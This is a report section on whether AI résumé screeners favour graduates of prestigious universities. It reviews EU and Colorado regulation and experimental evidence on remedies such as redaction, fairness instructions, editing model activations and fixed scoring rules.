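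The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026; Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act requires developers to look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Whether they must test for university prestige may therefore depend on how regulators interpret discrimination based on social origin.

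Colorado's original AI Act would have gone further than other American states' laws, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

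Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops both the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools in important decisions and keep records, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Those records could help an applicant find out that a tool had considered their university, but the law does not make a preference for prestigious universities illegal. Mills reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable since October 2026 to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the AI, though an applicant still needs a claim that discrimination law recognises.

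## Tests of ways to reduce the effect

An employer or journal that doesn't want a university's name to affect a model's scores can delete the name, tell the model to ignore it, or alter the model. It can also have the model extract facts from each application and then score those facts with a fixed rule. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on race and gender bias, so how well they would work on university prestige is partly guesswork.

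### Deleting the name

If software replaces "Harvard University" with "[university]" before a model receives a résumé, the name can't affect the model's response. Redaction is harder to enforce on a person, who may have seen the original or may look the applicant up online. People are also bad at working out what they would have decided without a fact they already know. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in language models. But an employer can give the redacted résumé to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't been given the university's name and can't search the web or open the original file.

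The rest of the text can still reveal the university. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, until the researchers changed the titles and abstracts. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended before the journal published the papers, but that data already included the titles and authors' names from preprints, working papers and press coverage. A journal could make similar changes to the copy it gives a model, but the model would then be reviewing a slightly different paper.

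Few job applicants are as well documented as published research, but their résumés contain other clues to where they studied. A Harvard graduate may list the *Harvard Crimson* newspaper, an internship at a bank that recruits on Harvard's campus and a part-time job in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Software that searches for "Harvard" will find only the newspaper. Deleting the internship would also remove evidence of the applicant's skill.

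An employer can measure how much redacted résumés still reveal by asking a model to estimate the chance that each applicant attended a prestigious university. Suppose it estimates 75 per cent for graduates of prestigious universities and 25 per cent for other graduates. If the university's name raised scores by 0.3 points, and scores rise in proportion to this estimated chance, the remaining gap is 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15 points, so deleting the name has removed only half of the effect. The résumés may also contain other signs of prestige, such as a famous journal's name, which had a much larger effect than the university's in the experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache.

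### When people hire without the name

South Korea has tried hiding university names in public hiring nationwide. In 2017 the government told public institutions to stop asking applicants for photographs, family background and the names of schools they had attended. The first stage covered 332 institutions, according to Jung's *Korea begins 'blind hiring' for all public jobs*. The policy was partly a response to the dominance of three universities in Seoul, known together as SKY, which Byun and Bastedo (2025) place at the top of a rigid hierarchy.

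Cho (2026) reports in *Should academic info be excluded in the hiring process?* that the share of new employees from the SKY universities at 223 public institutions and state-owned companies fell from 8 per cent in 2016 to 5.3 per cent in 2019. The share from universities outside the capital region rose from 43.7 to 53.1 per cent. But the government introduced regional hiring quotas at about the same time, which could explain much of the change. A 2023 study by a Korean research institute found that the influence of academic background fell at first and then fluctuated without a lasting decline. Its researchers suggested that employers had learned to infer applicants' backgrounds indirectly. A model screening résumés lacks an employer's motive to work out the missing university name, but clues in the résumé can still affect its output.

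Trials that hid applicants' identities, rather than their universities, had conflicting results. In a study of over 7,000 applications to The Hague's city government, leaving out personal data considerably raised the chance of selection for candidates with a migration background, according to Radboud University's *More objective application procedures ensure greater equality in selection*. In France, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon randomly assigned firms to receive anonymous or named résumés (*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, 2015). The trial covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

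Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. The firms had volunteered, so they may have been unusually favourable to minority candidates. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from making allowances, such as being more lenient about a gap in employment when the applicant had likely faced discrimination. If a model makes allowances for graduates of less prestigious universities, as some models did for college applicants whose disadvantage was visible, deleting university names will remove that benefit too.

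### Telling the model to ignore it

An instruction takes less work than redaction, but it leaves the information in the prompt. Christian and Mazor tested instructions on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the text mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

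| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those given when the model did not know the person's race. Some instructions still reduced the average differences between groups, and the last removed any detectable difference. Both can happen because a model told to ignore race may become more lenient with everyone. The groups then fare equally well, but many individuals get a different decision than they would have if the model had not known their race.

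The answers came closest to the blind ones when the model saw the decision of a fresh copy of itself that had received correctly redacted text. However, when the models could choose whether to request such a copy, they often didn't. Told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 requested one in 24 per cent of cases, and a third of its redacted texts still contained gendered pronouns. An employer would do better to redact every résumé before the model sees it. Using both an original and a blind copy also takes more computing time than scoring the redacted résumé.

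Instructions can also seem to work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT résumés with different names and one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. When the prompt was short, Black and white candidates had almost equal interview rates. They then added the job's location, the company's name and text about its culture from its careers page. When these details came from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Women also gained an advantage over men, usually a smaller one.

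Asking these commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed most of the racial gap, but the gap returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so the models weren't simply following a stated preference for diversity.

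Neither experiment tested an instruction to ignore university prestige. Such an instruction may be even harder to follow, because the model would have to disregard the university while still considering the degree. The results also cast doubt on the small prestige gaps that researchers have measured with short, generic requests, since adding a real company's description of itself might change those gaps as well.

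### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference to find a direction that distinguishes the two. Ignoring some rescaling, they then changed each set of activations v to

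v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, v · u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 2 along this direction and texts about the other average 6, the edit sets every position to 4. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

They took the directions from invented texts unrelated to the résumés, then tested the edit on four open models. They also tested it on résumés without names, adding only a line that said the applicant belonged to a university's "Alumni Tech Network". The university was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates, or those linked to historically Black universities, averaged over the four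 instructions. A negative figure means that the other group had the higher rate.

| Model | Names, short request | Names, Meta details | Names, after edit | Universities, Meta details | Universities, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

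University names therefore affected decisions even when the résumés were otherwise anonymous. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the names may also signal prestige, although they chose universities of broadly similar standing. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that an edit designed to remove race removed most of the gap. Details such as an alumni club would also remain on a résumé if an employer deleted only the education section.

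The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma 2, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It also changed the models' acceptance rates. With the Meta details, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 54 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this model accepted more candidates of both races after the edit than it had from the favoured group beforehand. An employer using the edit would need to reset its cut-off and have access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models do not normally offer.

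No published experiment appears to have tried removing university prestige from a model's activations. Researchers could find a direction that represents prestige by comparing activations for résumés that differ only in the university's name. But a model may represent prestige and ability in similar ways, so that removing prestige also weakens its response to ability. A test would have to check that the edited model could still distinguish strong résumés from weak ones.

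### Scoring by a fixed rule

In Basu and Chakraborty's method, the model only fills in a form with facts from the application, and a short computer program uses the form to make the decision. The table shows how often changing a supposedly irrelevant detail flipped a decision. These details include names, wording and signs of authority, and the results combine ten fields.

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
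|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Seven of the nine models became more consistent. GPT-5.2 became less consistent, probably because it filled in the form differently for the two versions, but chance may account for part of the change, since it made only 300 pairs of decisions without the rule. Basu and Chakraborty also rewrote the form's instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and report a further improvement, but only from five flips to four in 300 cases.

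In hiring, the flip rate for authority swaps fell from 10.9 per cent to zero (confidence interval up to 1.1 per cent). In finance, it fell from 22.6 to 10.3 per cent. In education, where the models decided on admissions, it rose from 0.9 to 12.2 per cent. The two sets of figures cover slightly different groups of models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The admissions form covered "program fit" as well as grades and test scores, and a model could judge fit differently when the source of a credential changes. But the hiring form also covered fit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

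The financial analyst in this example has six years' experience and an economics degree. The hiring form has fields for years of experience, skills, education and role fit. The rule below is invented, but it uses the kind of points system that Basu and Chakraborty give for loans.

| Field | Rule | Harvard | Bridgewater State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2 points for five years or more | 2 | 2 |
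| Skills | 1 point for all required skills | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 1 point for a relevant degree | 1 | 1 |
| Role fit | 1 point if the model writes "strong" | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 |

If the employer interviews everyone with at least 4 points, both versions get an interview. With a cut-off of 5, only the Harvard version does, because the model rated the same person's fit as "strong" in that version and "moderate" in the other. The employer could fix this by replacing role fit with something the model can look up, such as whether the applicant has worked in the same industry.

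A rule can also reward prestige even when the model fills in the form accurately. If the employer gave the education point only for a degree from one of the world's top 50 universities, the Harvard version would gain a point every time. A point for an internship at a firm that recruits only at such universities would have a similar but less obvious effect. But anyone with access to the rule can see how much each item counts, which is much harder with a model's own judgement.

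Writing a good rule for every job takes work, and Basu and Chakraborty accept that fixed rules handle unusual cases badly. Someone who taught themselves the required skills, for example, would lose the education point. Their experiment also measured consistency, not the quality of decisions, so a rule that rejected everyone would have a flip rate of zero.

### Whether selection gets worse

To test whether a remedy makes screening less accurate, researchers need candidates whose correct ranking they know. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created such candidates using 186 real job advertisements. They wrote a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made either a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. A good screener should always choose the stronger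 résumé of the pair.

When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 99 per cent of the time. When they differed by one, it was correct 87 or 93 per cent of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, while GPT-4o-mini was correct 50 to 59 per cent of the time. Most models' errors came from choosing neither candidate, which the test allowed, rather than from choosing the weaker one. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

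The method Castleman and colleagues used could show whether a university's name distracts a model from qualifications, although they didn't vary the university themselves. Suppose a model picks the stronger candidate 92 per cent of the time when that candidate went to Harvard and the weaker one to Bridgewater State, and 82 per cent when the universities are reversed. Its average is 87 per cent, so if it scores 88 per cent with both names deleted, deletion has made it slightly more accurate.

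This test assumes that the university's name gives no information about ability, because the researchers define the stronger candidate by the listed qualifications alone. An employer could check this by giving every applicant in a trial the same work sample, having someone mark it without seeing the résumé, and comparing how well résumé scores predict the marks with and without the university's name. Using past employees' original résumés and job performance would be less reliable. If the employer had demanded more from Bridgewater State applicants, those it hired would be unusually good, and the comparison would understate how informative the name is among applicants.

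The usual argument for giving some weight to a university's name concerns new graduates, and a Korean human resources manager made this argument to Cho. Park Nam-gi, an emeritus professor of education, argued that Korean universities select students by ability and teach them well, so hiring on merit will naturally favour graduates of elite universities. Some employers also blame blind hiring for poor matches between recruits and jobs. One manager quoted in *Turns out knowing little about a job applicant is less than ideal* said highly educated recruits could end up in repetitive jobs, and turnover among new employees had once reached 26 per cent.

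That last complaint is about hiding the level of education. An employer can keep the level on the résumé and delete the university's name. Employers can also collect better evidence. A hiring manager at a Korean media company told Cho that the company's own tests showed applicants' abilities very clearly. Korean research institutes complained that they could no longer recognise people trained at renowned laboratories. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Government Advocates Fairness Yet Abolishes Blind Recruitment?* replied that most of the institutes could judge papers, patents and technologies instead.

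Deleting the university's name may also reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two universities, and skill within each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the approximate correlation between an employer's best estimate of skill and actual skill, where 1 is perfect. The reliability of the other evidence is g in the formula for statistical discrimination.

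| Difference between universities' averages | Reliability of other evidence | With the name | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 points | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Even with a large difference and a mediocre résumé, the university's name improves the estimate only slightly, and that assumes the employer knows the true averages. The name would matter more to an employer with little or no other evidence, but that employer can still have the model score the redacted résumé and then add a fixed number of points for the university. The employer would then know exactly how much the name counted, and could reduce the points if the work samples didn't justify them.
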